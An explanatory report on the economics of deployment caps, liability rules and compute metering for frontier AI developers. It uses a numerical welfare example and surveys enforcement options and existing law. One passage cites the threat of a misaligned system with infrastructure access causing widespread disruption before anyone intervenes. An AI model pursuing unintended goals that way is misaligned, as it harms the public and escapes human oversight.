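# Deployment caps and liability rules for frontier AI developers

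## Investment, release and the harm that grows with scale

A deployment cap is a regulator's upper limit on how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model is used. That amount, the model's deployed scale, could be measured in users, running copies, tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) or the computing power used to run the model. A liability rule determines when the company behind the model must pay for harm the model causes. Under strict liability the company pays even if it was careful, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Both instruments apply to frontier developers, the companies that train and offer the most capable general-purpose models, and are meant to change what is profitable for them.

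### Four decisions

A frontier developer first invests in capability by paying researchers, buying data, and renting or building the computing power that training needs. It then decides how much to spend on safety, which includes anything that lowers the expected harm of each unit of deployment, such as testing for dangerous abilities, training the model to refuse some requests, and guarding its weights (the file of learned parameters) against theft. The economics of accidents calls this kind of spending "care". Next, the developer decides whether to release the model. Finally, it influences the deployed scale through price, access rules and the number of machines it sets aside for customers.

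The order of investment and release matters because a company that has already spent billions on training compares the revenue from release only with the costs still ahead of it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, formally models a similar order, in which the provider of a language model first chooses its safety investment, then bargains with business customers over fees, and the volume of use is determined last.

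Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, so a developer may set its safety budget before it knows which risks the budget must address. Developers can also expand access to a model in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this release as a way to learn about risks before a wider rollout.

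### Why the developer's choice differs from society's

External harm is harm that falls on people other than the developer and its customers, such as someone who loses savings to a fraudster using a chatbot, or a town that loses electricity after an automated cyberattack. Customers who expect a model to harm them will pay less for it, which reduces the developer's revenue. Outsiders can't reduce its revenue this way because they don't pay for the model.

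Guerreiro and colleagues express the gap as two inequalities. Let *v* be what a household gains from using the model, after subtracting any harm the household expects to suffer from its own use. Let *e* be the expected harm that one more user imposes on each of the *N* households in the country, and let χ be the developer's own exposure to the harm, relative to a household's. Society gains from release when *v* is at least (*N* + χ)*e*, but the developer releases when *v* is at least χ*e*. If χ is 1, the developer suffers as much as one household does, so in a country of 100 million households it counts about one hundred-millionth of the damage. If χ is 0, it counts none. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume, rather than show from evidence about actual companies, that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. This assumption widens the gap, but the gap exists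 without it.

Even an unregulated developer has some commercial reason to spend on safety. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to serve customers. Bad legal advice about cancellations damages an agency's reputation, so the agency will pay more for a safer model, and the model's provider collects part of that extra payment. The provider may still underinvest because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. Tsoy's analysis covers lower-impact errors and sets catastrophic risks aside. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against disasters that mostly harm strangers than against errors that embarrass them. The argument for caps and liability rests mainly on the risk of these disasters.

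Safety spending and scale are separate margins, meaning that a developer can get either one right and the other wrong. The point comes from accident law. A driver chooses how fast to drive and also how many miles to drive, and careful driving does not make the miles harmless. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, first worked out what this implies for legal rules, and his later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), states the result compactly. Society wants to maximise

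b(z) − z(x + p(x)h),

where *z* is the number of times someone engages in an activity, *b*(*z*) the benefit, *x* the cost of care on each occasion, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident and *h* the harm it does. The best level of care makes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* as small as possible. The best level of activity is the one at which the benefit of one more occasion just equals what remains of that sum, which still includes the accidents that good care fails to prevent. Together the two conditions describe the social optimum: the safety spending and the deployed scale that maximise total benefit minus total cost, external harm included.

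### A running example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates, and all amounts are in billions of dollars. The model is already trained, so the cost of training is sunk. Deployed scale *q* runs from 0, no release, to 1, the point at which no further customer would pay anything. The model's total benefit is 100*q* − 50*q*², and the developer captures all of it as revenue. The only possible accident is a catastrophe that costs outsiders 5,000 (five trillion dollars). Its probability is 2% × *q* if the developer spends nothing on safety and 0.6% × *q* if it spends 8, so the expected harm is 100*q* in the first case and 30*q* in the second.

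The developer bears none of the 5,000 and would gain nothing by spending the 8, so it keeps the 8 and expands until the last customer's willingness to pay reaches zero. The best choice for society is to spend the 8 and stop expanding when one more unit of scale brings in no more than the 30 of expected harm it adds, which gives 100 − 100*q* = 30, or *q* = 0.7.

| | Unregulated developer | Social optimum |
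|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | 0 | 8 |
| Deployed scale *q* | 1 | 0.7 |
| Benefit | 50 | 45.5 |
| Probability of catastrophe | 2% | 0.42% |
| Expected external harm | 100 | 21 |
| Developer's profit | 50 | 37.5 |
| Welfare (profit minus expected harm) | −50 | 16.5 |

The unregulated release ends well in 98 cases out of 100, and in those cases the developer looks successful. The −50 is an average over all the cases, including the two in which outsiders lose 5,000.

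Correcting only the safety spending, so that the developer spends the 8 but stays at full scale, raises welfare from −50 to 12. Correcting only the scale, by cutting it to 0.7 with no safety spending, raises welfare to −24.5, which is still worse than no release. Without the safety spending, any positive scale lowers welfare, because the expected harm of 100*q* cancels the first term of the benefit and leaves −50*q*². Safety matters more than scale here because of the numbers chosen, and with a less effective safety programme scale would matter more.

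The example departs from Shavell in one respect. He treats care as a cost incurred on each occasion, like driving slowly on every trip, so the right amount of care does not depend on the number of trips. The safety investment of 8 in the example is a fixed sum, more like the cost of a research programme whose results protect every copy of the model. It reduces expected harm to society by 70*q*, where *q* is the scale of deployment, so it is worth making only if *q* exceeds 8/70, or about 0.11. The investment is less valuable when the deployment is smaller, which is one reason a cap can affect safety spending as well as scale.

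With the same figures, a developer that expects a profit of 50 is willing to spend up to 50 on building the model. The model is worth at most 16.5 to society before training costs, and only if someone makes sure that the developer deploys it well. The distortion at release therefore also leads the developer to invest too much in capability.

This example makes many simplifications, including the assumption that the developer captures the whole benefit. Guerreiro and colleagues assume the same for their single developer, which charges households the most they will pay. If the developer instead had to charge every customer the same price, it would need to set that price at 100 − 100*q* to sell a scale of *q*. Its revenue would be 100*q* − 100*q*², which is highest at *q* = 0.5, and customers would keep 12.5 of the benefit. Market power would hold scale below the social optimum even without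 regulation, so a cap at 0.7 would have no effect. Welfare would still be negative, at −12.5, because the developer would still spend nothing on safety.

Competition would undo this. Serving a customer costs nothing in the example, so rivals would drive the price towards zero and return scale towards 1. They would also shrink the profit from which a developer could pay for safety. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgments, describes their ratings of catastrophic harm as consistent with competitive pressure against precaution. The example leaves out both rivals and learning. It assumes that everyone knows the 2% and the 0.6% from the start, whereas actual developers and regulators disagree about such figures and might revise them after a limited release.

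### How harm grows with use

The catastrophe in the example is a single event, but the expected harm from it is proportional to scale because each additional unit of use adds the same amount to its probability. Many ordinary harms are proportional to scale for a simpler reason, which is that twice as many conversations produce roughly twice as many attempts at fraud and pieces of bad advice. Tsoy assumes that accidents rise in line with the number of tokens, and Guerreiro and colleagues make external harm proportional to the number of users. This is the natural first assumption, but both works use it for convenience and neither tests it.

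Other harms can grow faster than use. The clearest mechanism is shared failure. Suppose one model does a share *s* of some kind of work and the same share of the checking, with checks assigned at random. The model then checks its own work in *s*² of all cases. If its share rises from 20% to 40%, the share of work in which its blind spots can pass both stages rises from 4% to 16%. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn about such correlated blind spots when firms use AI to verify AI. They add a slower mechanism, dependence. As firms automate entry-level work, fewer people acquire the expertise to check the machines, so each error is harder to catch than it would have been at a smaller scale. Interactions between copies may also make harm grow faster than use, since the number of possible pairs rises roughly with the square of the number of copies. These arguments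 are theoretical. How steeply harm rises with use for any actual model is an open question, and the value of a cap depends a good deal on the answer.

A single copy of a model is enough to cause some harms. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, that has access to critical infrastructure and could cause widespread disruption before anyone intervenes. Anderljung and colleagues list models that let a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon. They also stress proliferation, the spread of a model beyond the reach of its developer's safeguards. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, where limits on the developer's own deployment do not apply, even before the developer releases it.

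Halving scale has very different effects under the three relations. The table uses the benefit from the example, with no safety spending and with expected harm at full scale set to 100 in every row.

| Relation between harm and scale | Expected harm at *q* = 1 | Expected harm at *q* = 0.5 | Welfare at *q* = 1 | Welfare at *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use (100*q*) | 100 | 50 | −50 | −12.5 |
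| Faster than use (100*q*²) | 100 | 25 | −50 | 12.5 |
| One copy is enough (100 at any scale above 0) | 100 | 100 | −50 | −62.5 |

A cap helps when harm is proportional to use, and helps more when harm grows faster than use. In the last row, a cap leaves society worse off because it removes a quarter of the benefit and none of the harm.

The last row is slightly overstated. If a disaster requires one malicious customer, having more customers makes it more likely that such a person is among them. With *n* customers, each of whom has an independent chance *r* of causing the disaster, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For small *n* this is close to *rn*, so harm is again roughly proportional to the number of customers, but the probability levels off as *n* grows. If *r* is one in a thousand, a cut from 10,000 customers to 5,000 lowers the probability only from 99.995%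 to 99.3%. A very tight limit on access can therefore reduce the risk of misuse by a single customer somewhat, but a cap that a commercial developer would tolerate hardly reduces it. Spending on security, or not training the model at all, is a better defence against theft.

### Prices and quantities, before harm and after

Regulators have two broad ways to move a developer from *q* = 1 towards *q* = 0.7. A price instrument charges for the activity and lets the developer decide how much of it to do. The standard case is a Pigouvian tax, which equals the external harm the activity is expected to cause. A quantity instrument, such as a deployment cap, fixes the amount directly. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that with complete knowledge the choice between them makes no difference, because every quantity the authority might order has a price that produces it. In the example,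 a tax of 30 per unit of scale and a cap at 0.7 lead to the same scale.

Neither of them gets the developer to spend on safety. A developer that owes 30 per unit with or without safety measures will release 0.7 and not spend the 8. To influence both safety spending and release, the tax has to depend on the actual risk, at 100 per unit without the measures and 30 with them. The developer then earns 16.5 if it spends the 8 and nothing if it doesn't, so it spends. But the regulator has to verify the measures and know how much they reduce the risk.

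A tax and a cap can lead to different results when the regulator is uncertain about a model's value. If the safety measures are in place and the model turns out to be 50% more valuable than the regulator thought, with a benefit of 150*q* − 75*q*², the tax of 30 lets scale rise to 0.8, while the cap holds it at 0.7. With proportional harm, the tax gives the right scale because one more unit still does 30 of harm to outsiders. If harm grew faster than use, the additional scale could be very harmful, and the cap would be the safer mistake. Shavell objects that the cap has this advantage only over a tax with a constant rate, and that a tax whose rate rises with quantity would do better than either. The objection is sound where the regulator can work out such a schedule, which for AI requires knowing how harm grows with scale.

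Rules also differ in when they act. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) separates policies that act before harm occurs, such as safety standards, Pigouvian taxes and tradable permits, from liability, which applies after harm and influences earlier conduct only through the threat of a lawsuit. This distinction is separate from the one between price and quantity instruments. A deployment cap limits quantity before harm occurs, while strict liability works like a price that the developer pays afterwards, and only if harm occurs.

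A developer that deploys at full scale without safety measures pays 100 under the Pigouvian tax. Under strict liability, it has a 2% chance of owing 5,000. The expected amount owed is 100 in both cases, but a developer with assets of 500 could pay the tax and couldn't cover the liability.

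## What a cap would count and how it would be enforced

To turn the running example's best scale, *q* = 0.7, into a rule, a regulator has to choose a unit it can count, and it needs a way to find out when the developer's own count is wrong. The unit determines which harms the cap limits. It also determines how long the cap keeps binding, because the amount of work a developer gets out of one customer or one chip changes from year to year.

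### Possible units

A cap could count users, the most familiar unit. The number of people with access tracks harms that depend on reach, such as bad advice that many people follow, or the chance that at least one customer is malicious. But the developer knows how many accounts it has, not how many people use them, because one person can open several accounts and a business customer can build the model into a product with millions of users.

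Customers also vary widely in how much they use. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 700 million each. Meta would count as one customer under a cap on customers and as 85,000 users under a cap on users. Neither count would change if every employee started a thousand agents (programs in which a model carries out long tasks by itself), and cheaper models make that more likely.

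Counting running copies or agents would catch this. It tracks different harms, such as worker displacement and the failures that arise when many copies interact or share a blind spot. But it is hard to define one copy. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a large model whose weights anyone can download, reaches its highest output when it serves about 870 users at once on requests with 8,000 tokens of input. With 25,000 tokens of input, the number falls to 130. A regulator could count that rack as one copy or as 870. Agents can also start other agents and shut them down within seconds, and only the developer's or customer's software records this. A customer limited to ten agents can also give each one more work.

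A token count tracks harms that grow with the volume of output, as accidents do in Tsoy's model. Developers already bill many customers by the token, so an auditor can check the logs against invoices. The count depends on which tokens are included. Google says it handles 1.2 billion tokens a second, which very likely includes the text its models read as well as the text they write. If they read eight tokens for each one they write, the output is about 130 million a second. A token from a small model summarising search results also counts as much as one from a frontier model planning a cyberattack. Cheaper hardware doesn't loosen a token cap, but a better model may finish the same task in fewer tokens.

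Inference compute, the computing power used to run models, tracks how much AI work a developer can do in total, whatever its customers want. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an elementary step of arithmetic. Companies other than the developer can observe its use, since large amounts of computing happen in data centres that draw a lot of power and often have a different owner. But the same amount of compute can produce very different amounts of output. Epoch AI estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could write 20 billion tokens a second on requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million on requests with 128,000. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* adds that FLOP per second is becoming a less consistent measure as chip designs diverge, with some makers now building a particular model directly into the silicon.

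A regulator could instead list the sectors or tasks in which customers may use a model. This suits harms that depend on where the model is used, such as in controlling a power grid. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, include such restrictions among the ways a developer can limit a model after release, and point out that they require the developer to know its customers. The customer knows what the work is for and the developer can read the prompts, but a cloud provider normally sees neither. A customer can hide a forbidden project by splitting it into tasks that look harmless. The list also doesn't limit how much a model is used within a permitted sector, so a model that becomes ten times cheaper to run may do ten times as much work there. A list of permitted tasks therefore works better alongside a numerical cap than in place of one.

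### From a compute ceiling to copies

A fixed cap can quickly go out of date. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2025) proposes a ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running an AI system. If a regulator applied that ceiling to everything one developer runs for its customers, the developer could use about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI could use about 10²⁵ FLOP a day to run its models in 2025, so the ceiling would have been close to binding.

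The same analysis estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses between 100 and 600 billion FLOP to produce a token. At 300 billion, the ceiling allows about 29 trillion tokens a day. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At 4 million, the ceiling allows about 7.2 million copies, each doing a person's daily work on those tasks the model can do. The inputs of 300 billion FLOP and 4 million tokens are round numbers from the middle of wide ranges, and the ends of those ranges give anything from 2 million to more than 100 million copies.

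Algorithms then improve, which lowers the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast that cost fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It used open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because anyone can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining efficiency gain was about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.22, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. The table applies these rates to the 7.2 million copies, holding the quality of their work constant.

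| | Gain of 1.54 times a year | Gain of 3.22 times a year | Gain of 6.75 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies allowed after one year | 11 million | 23 million | 49 million |
| Copies allowed after two years | 17 million | 75 million | 328 million |
| Ceiling that would keep copies at 7.2 million after two years, in FLOP per second | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |

In the running example, suppose the regulator caps compute at the amount a scale of 0.7 needs today. Once efficiency has risen by 43%, that compute is enough for a scale of 1, where the developer would have stopped anyway, so the cap no longer binds. This takes less than four months at the central rate and about ten months at the slowest rate in the table.

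Models of a given size improve faster at some tasks than at others. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and found no detectable improvement over time among models of the same size. On reasoning benchmarks, however, the capability of a model of a given size doubles roughly every three and a half months. A compute cap would therefore become less restrictive much faster for coding or planning than for work that depends on memorised facts.

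Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks, by contrast, rises 3- to 18-fold a year because the models are larger and reason at greater length. Under a fixed cap, a developer could run many more copies of last year's model but perhaps fewer of this year's.

The rule must also specify whether it counts a chip's rated speed, which is what the chip could do at full load, or the operations it actually performs. The two differ because chips that serve customers spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, and that these ran at between 5% and 30% of their rated speed. By Aguirre's rough conversion, 1,000 H100s make 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the fleet's rated speed was 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A regulator would have found OpenAI at nearly five times the ceiling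 by rated speed, and about 16% over it by operations performed.

### Records, account limits and cloud providers

Enforcement would probably start with the developer's own records. The regulator would publish a counting standard, the developer would log and report its usage, and an auditor would compare the logs with invoices, chip-hours and electricity bills. Casper (2025) argues that a standard for counting the compute used to develop a model has to settle which activities count, limit gaming and avoid discouraging responsible risk management. Counting the compute used to run a model raises the same questions. For example, if the count includes a filter that checks each answer for dangerous content, a developer close to its cap has a reason to switch the filter off.

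An auditor can also pick logged requests at random and run them again to see whether the model gives the recorded answers. In the discussion of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, one reader objects that this means giving the auditor the model's weights. Another replies that researchers are working on ways to split a model so that the auditor never holds all of it. Even if that works, re-running a request can only show that its log entry is genuine, and can't reveal requests that the developer left out of the log.

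Where the regulator needs outside evidence, public information is too imprecise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) combines financial filings, analysts' estimates and companies' statements about electrical power. Its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. With a range that wide, a regulator could not tell that a developer was running 50% above its cap.

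Limits on accounts act earlier, at the interface customers use to reach the model. O'Brien and colleagues list limits on the number of prompts, on calls to outside software, on end users, and on the applications customers build. They intend these as emergency measures for developers, but a regulator could order them as standing rules. In one of their invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly prompt limit. Agents that used to stall several minutes into each hour now run without a break, and some users employ them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

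A limit per account restrains individual heavy users, which a cap on the developer's total does not. It depends on identity checks, because a heavy user could otherwise open many accounts. It also works only while the developer controls access, so the developer can't enforce it after publishing the model's weights.

Cloud providers can supply a second count. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. These providers know how many chips a developer has and can measure how heavily it uses them. A provider has a financial interest in the result, since it earns more when the developer runs more, but a false report would require two companies to cooperate instead of one acting alone. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' machines, so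 for them both counts come from the same corporate group.

Chip-hours also don't distinguish deployment from research. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to run models for customers and the other half for research, including training. A report on all its chips would therefore give an upper bound on deployment about twice the true figure. For a closer estimate, the regulator could require developers to serve customers from separate, registered clusters, but it would then have to check that no developer was also serving them from its research clusters.

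### Aguirre's metered chips

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre proposes building the check into AI chips themselves. Phones already have similar controls: they block operating systems that their maker hasn't approved, and owners can lock a stolen one remotely. Under the proposal, each chip holds a secret cryptographic key. A "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, licenses a certain amount of computing, measured in time, FLOP or perhaps tokens. When the chip has used up its allowance, it stops until the governor grants more. If the allowances are small, the governor can turn a model off by not renewing them. Several parties could share the role, with each renewal requiring signatures from some minimum number of them.

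Two further controls would make the metering harder to evade. The governor can limit the size of a cluster by restricting which other chips a chip may connect to. It can also estimate a chip's location by timing an exchange of signed messages with the chip, because no signal travels faster than light.

An example in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* requires a cluster to get regular permission from a remote governor once it can do 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That is about 1,000 H100s, or 100 of the newer B200s, costing about $5 million in total. Whoever holds the hardware reports its total computation to a national agency, and later to an international one as well.

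Aguirre adds two ceilings, which governments could adjust. The first is 10²⁷ FLOP for the total computation behind any output of a model. This total includes the training of the model and of any larger model that helped to teach it, so the ceiling mainly limits training. The second is the 10²⁰ FLOP per second from the conversion above. Training and deployment above either ceiling would be illegal until an international agreement lifted the limit.

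Aguirre's second ceiling limits how large and fast a single connected system can be, which fits his aim of preventing superintelligence, but it doesn't cap a developer's total deployment. It applies to the computing behind the next output in a series, divided by the time since the last one, so two systems that don't feed into each other would each have their own limit of 10²⁰. A developer could run a hundred such systems, each with almost as much computing as OpenAI used for all its customers in 2025, without breaking the rule. To cap total deployment, a regulator would have to add up the computing used by all the systems. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and probably won't prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low. He combines it with licensing and strict liability.

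The metering is more useful for a deployment cap than the ceilings are. A governor who licenses a fixed amount of FLOP each month caps a developer's computing directly, without relying on the developer's logs. Aguirre maintains that a first version could be built with what today's chips contain, though according to the appendixes a robust one would require changes to later generations. Counting a chip's operations still doesn't show whether they were used for a customer's request or an experiment.

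Aguirre also expects his numbers to become outdated. As hardware gets faster, smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips will exceed a fixed threshold, and better algorithms may require a lower cap. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at that rate, he writes, a computation limit would not be useful for very long. The central estimate is higher, at a factor of 3.22 each year.

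### Tiered access

Toh and Jain, in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (September 2026), consider who may use a model but not how much they use it. They sort AI systems into three tiers. The first is for learning and is open to anyone, and its systems have deliberately limited abilities. The second is for research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The third holds frontier systems and is open only to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public weights. Developers currently make these access decisions themselves, but Toh and Jain want independent public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers and oversee access.

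A system's tier is the highest one indicated by any of four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where it operates, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. A developer therefore can't move a powerful model into the first tier by calling it educational. The regulator also limits how widely a system can be accessed, and this limit tightens as capability, autonomy or stakes rise and loosens with demonstrated safety.

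The proposal is still an outline, with no numerical boundary between the tiers, no unit for breadth of access, and no penalties or inspection procedure. The formula for permitted access requires the regulator to know how expected risk depends on capability, autonomy, stakes and the strength of the controls, which nobody has estimated for a real model. The formula also leaves out the volume of use, so with the controls held constant, it assigns the same risk to a vetted company that runs ten agents and one that runs ten million.

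Toh and Jain acknowledge that the scheme depends on institutions and on a young science of evaluation, and that it concentrates frontier capability in fewer hands. A regulator could use it to decide who gets access under a deployment cap, but would still have to set the cap.

### Scale in existing law

Most numerical thresholds in AI law concern training. Maldonado compares several of them in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and applies its strictest duties only to developers with revenue of $500 million or more. New York and Illinois have adopted matching definitions. These thresholds trigger duties but don't prohibit anything.

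The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed capping training through an international agreement that would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026). Unlike a deployment cap, which leaves training alone, this cap would restrict which models can exist without limiting the use of those that do. Training compute is also a less informative measure of a model than it used to be, because newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question.

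The European Union's AI Act takes account of how many people use a model. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways a model can enter that class. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model individually, using criteria in Annex XIII. According to the Act's *Recital 111*, these include the number of business users and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can reach. A model below the training threshold can therefore acquire the extra duties partly because many people use it. The number of users is one factor in an overall judgement, and a high number doesn't oblige the provider to turn anyone away.

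China uses fixed user numbers for a much narrower class of services. The Cyberspace Administration and four other bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, with effect from 15 July (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of speaking to maintain an emotional relationship with the public in China. Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, gives AI companions and virtual partners as typical cases and notes that the rules don't cover ordinary customer service and work assistants.

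A provider must carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial authorities when its service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the same figures. Reaching either threshold doesn't itself stop the service from growing. A provider would gain little by splitting one large service into several small ones, because launching each new service also requires an assessment.

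## How a fixed cap changes safety spending, research and release

Suppose a regulator can measure deployed scale well enough to hold the developer in the running example to *q* = 0.7, the best scale for society. This fixed cap lowers the developer's profit from 50 to 45.5 but leaves welfare at −24.5, because the developer still spends nothing on safety. The safety programme would cost it 8 and earn it nothing, since the cap stays at 0.7 no matter how dangerous the model is.

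A tighter cap reduces the loss but can't turn it into a gain, because welfare without the programme is −50*q*² at any scale. The best fixed cap is therefore zero, which amounts to a ban.

| Rule | Safety spending | Developer's profit | Expected harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Fixed cap at 0.7 | 0 | 45.5 | 70 | −24.5 |
| Fixed cap at 0.3 | 0 | 25.5 | 30 | −4.5 |
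| Fixed cap at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permit for 0.7, only with verified safety spending | 8 | 37.5 | 21 | 16.5 |

This result depends on how dangerous the model is without the programme. If the expected harm were 60*q* instead of 100*q*, the best fixed cap would be 0.4 and welfare would be 8, about half of what society could get with the safety programme in place. A fixed cap can therefore do some good when a model is worth using even without further safety work.

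A fixed cap can also discourage safety spending that the developer would otherwise choose. Suppose the developer bears 15% of the expected harm, because it would lose customers and staff in a disaster. With no cap, it would spend the 8 on the safety programme and deploy at a scale of about 0.96, and welfare would be 13.2. Under a cap of 0.7, the programme prevents only 49 of expected harm. The developer's share of that is 7.35, which is less than 8, so it drops the programme and welfare falls to −24.5. This happens only if the developer bears between about 12% and 16% of the harm. With a larger share, it spends the 8 even under the cap, and welfare reaches 16.5.

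### What the regulator has to verify

In the last row of the table, the regulator grants a permit for a scale of 0.7 if the developer has made the safety investment, and allows no release otherwise. The developer makes a profit of 37.5 if it invests and nothing if it doesn't, so it spends the 8 on safety.

A developer that doesn't comply can be allowed to deploy at a limited scale and still have a reason to comply. Without the safety programme, it would earn 37.5 at a scale of 0.5, so an unconditional allowance below 0.5 preserves that reason and one above 0.5 removes it. A cap that rises as evidence comes in relies on the same incentive.

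The regulator also has to detect cheating. Suppose the developer can fake the investment at no cost, but loses the whole 45.5 if an audit exposes it. The developer does better by being honest as long as audits catch at least 18% of cheats. That is not a demanding standard, but this assumes the regulator would actually withdraw a product with paying customers.

Verifying that the safety measures work is harder. If the developer spends the 8 and the measures don't work, welfare at a scale of 0.7 is −32.5. A regulator that puts the probability of success at *π* expects welfare of 16.5*π* − 32.5(1 − *π*), which is positive only if *π* is above about two-thirds. If *π* is lower, the regulator should refuse the permit. A cap of 0.7 can therefore produce the social optimum or a large loss, depending on what the regulator can check.

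### Investment and release

A developer that expects the cap before it starts training will spend at most 45.5 on building the model instead of 50. The 30% cut in scale lowers this limit by only 9%, because the cap excludes the customers who would have paid least. The cap therefore stops a project that costs 47 but not one that costs 40. If the regulator announces the cap after training, it comes too late to affect this decision.

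The cap reduces the return on some improvements much more than on others. If research makes every use of the model 20% more valuable, it adds 10 to profit without the cap and 9.1 with it. If research instead attracts 20% more customers at every price, it adds 10 without the cap but only 4.1 with it. A developer under a cap therefore has more reason to improve the model for its existing customers than to look for new ones.

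A cap on computing power also encourages research into efficiency, which can make the cap ineffective. In the example, a 43% gain in efficiency is enough to stop a cap of 0.7 from binding, and it raises profit by 4.5. Without the cap, the same gain would add no profit, because the example assumes that serving customers costs nothing.

A developer might withhold a model mainly when the cap is tight. At a cap of 0.05, the model earns 4.9, so a developer that must spend 5 to launch it would not release it. It might use the model internally and wait for the regulator to raise the cap. At a cap of 0.7, waiting makes little sense because the developer would give up 45.5 now for the chance to earn another 4.5 later. Waiting is more attractive if release causes the developer harms that don't shrink with the scale of deployment. For instance, rivals can train their own models on a released model's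 answers even if it has few customers. These conclusions come from the numerical example, not from observing how developers have responded to a cap.

### When harm rises steeply with scale

A tax and a cap lead to different scales when the regulator is unsure how valuable a model will be. Weitzman asked which kind of instrument does less damage in that situation. In one of his examples, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price for each flight would attract the cheapest planes, but too few might come, which would be a disaster. Ordering the flights directly is the better choice, even though it wastes some money.

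Whether a tax or a quantity limit is better depends on how fast the value of another unit of deployment falls as scale grows, and how fast the harm from another unit rises. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2002) summarises the rule that, under certain conditions, a tax is better if that value falls faster than that harm rises, and a quantity limit is better if the harm rises faster. This is because a mistake about scale does the most damage when harm rises quickly.

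In the running example, the value of another unit falls at a slope of 100. Suppose every customer's willingness to pay could be 10 higher or 10 lower than the regulator expects, and the regulator sets either the best fixed cap or the best constant-rate tax. The table shows the welfare lost under each policy, in billions of dollars, compared with a regulator that knew the true willingness to pay. It leaves out the decision about safety spending.

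| Expected harm | Slope of marginal harm | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use, with the safety programme (30*q*) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Faster than use, with the safety programme (30*q*²) | 60 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Faster than use, without it (100*q*²) | 200 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The loss under the tax equals the loss under the cap times the square of the slope of marginal harm divided by the slope of marginal benefit. In the last row, marginal harm is twice as steep as marginal benefit, so the loss under the tax is four times as large. The second and third rows differ only in whether the developer has carried out the safety programme, which makes marginal harm rise less steeply, enough to make the tax the better choice. The case for a cap is therefore strongest for models whose harm grows faster than use and whose developers have done little to contain it.

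Neither a per-unit tax nor a cap above zero helps with a catastrophe that one copy can cause, because further copies add no harm.

#### The reply from taxation

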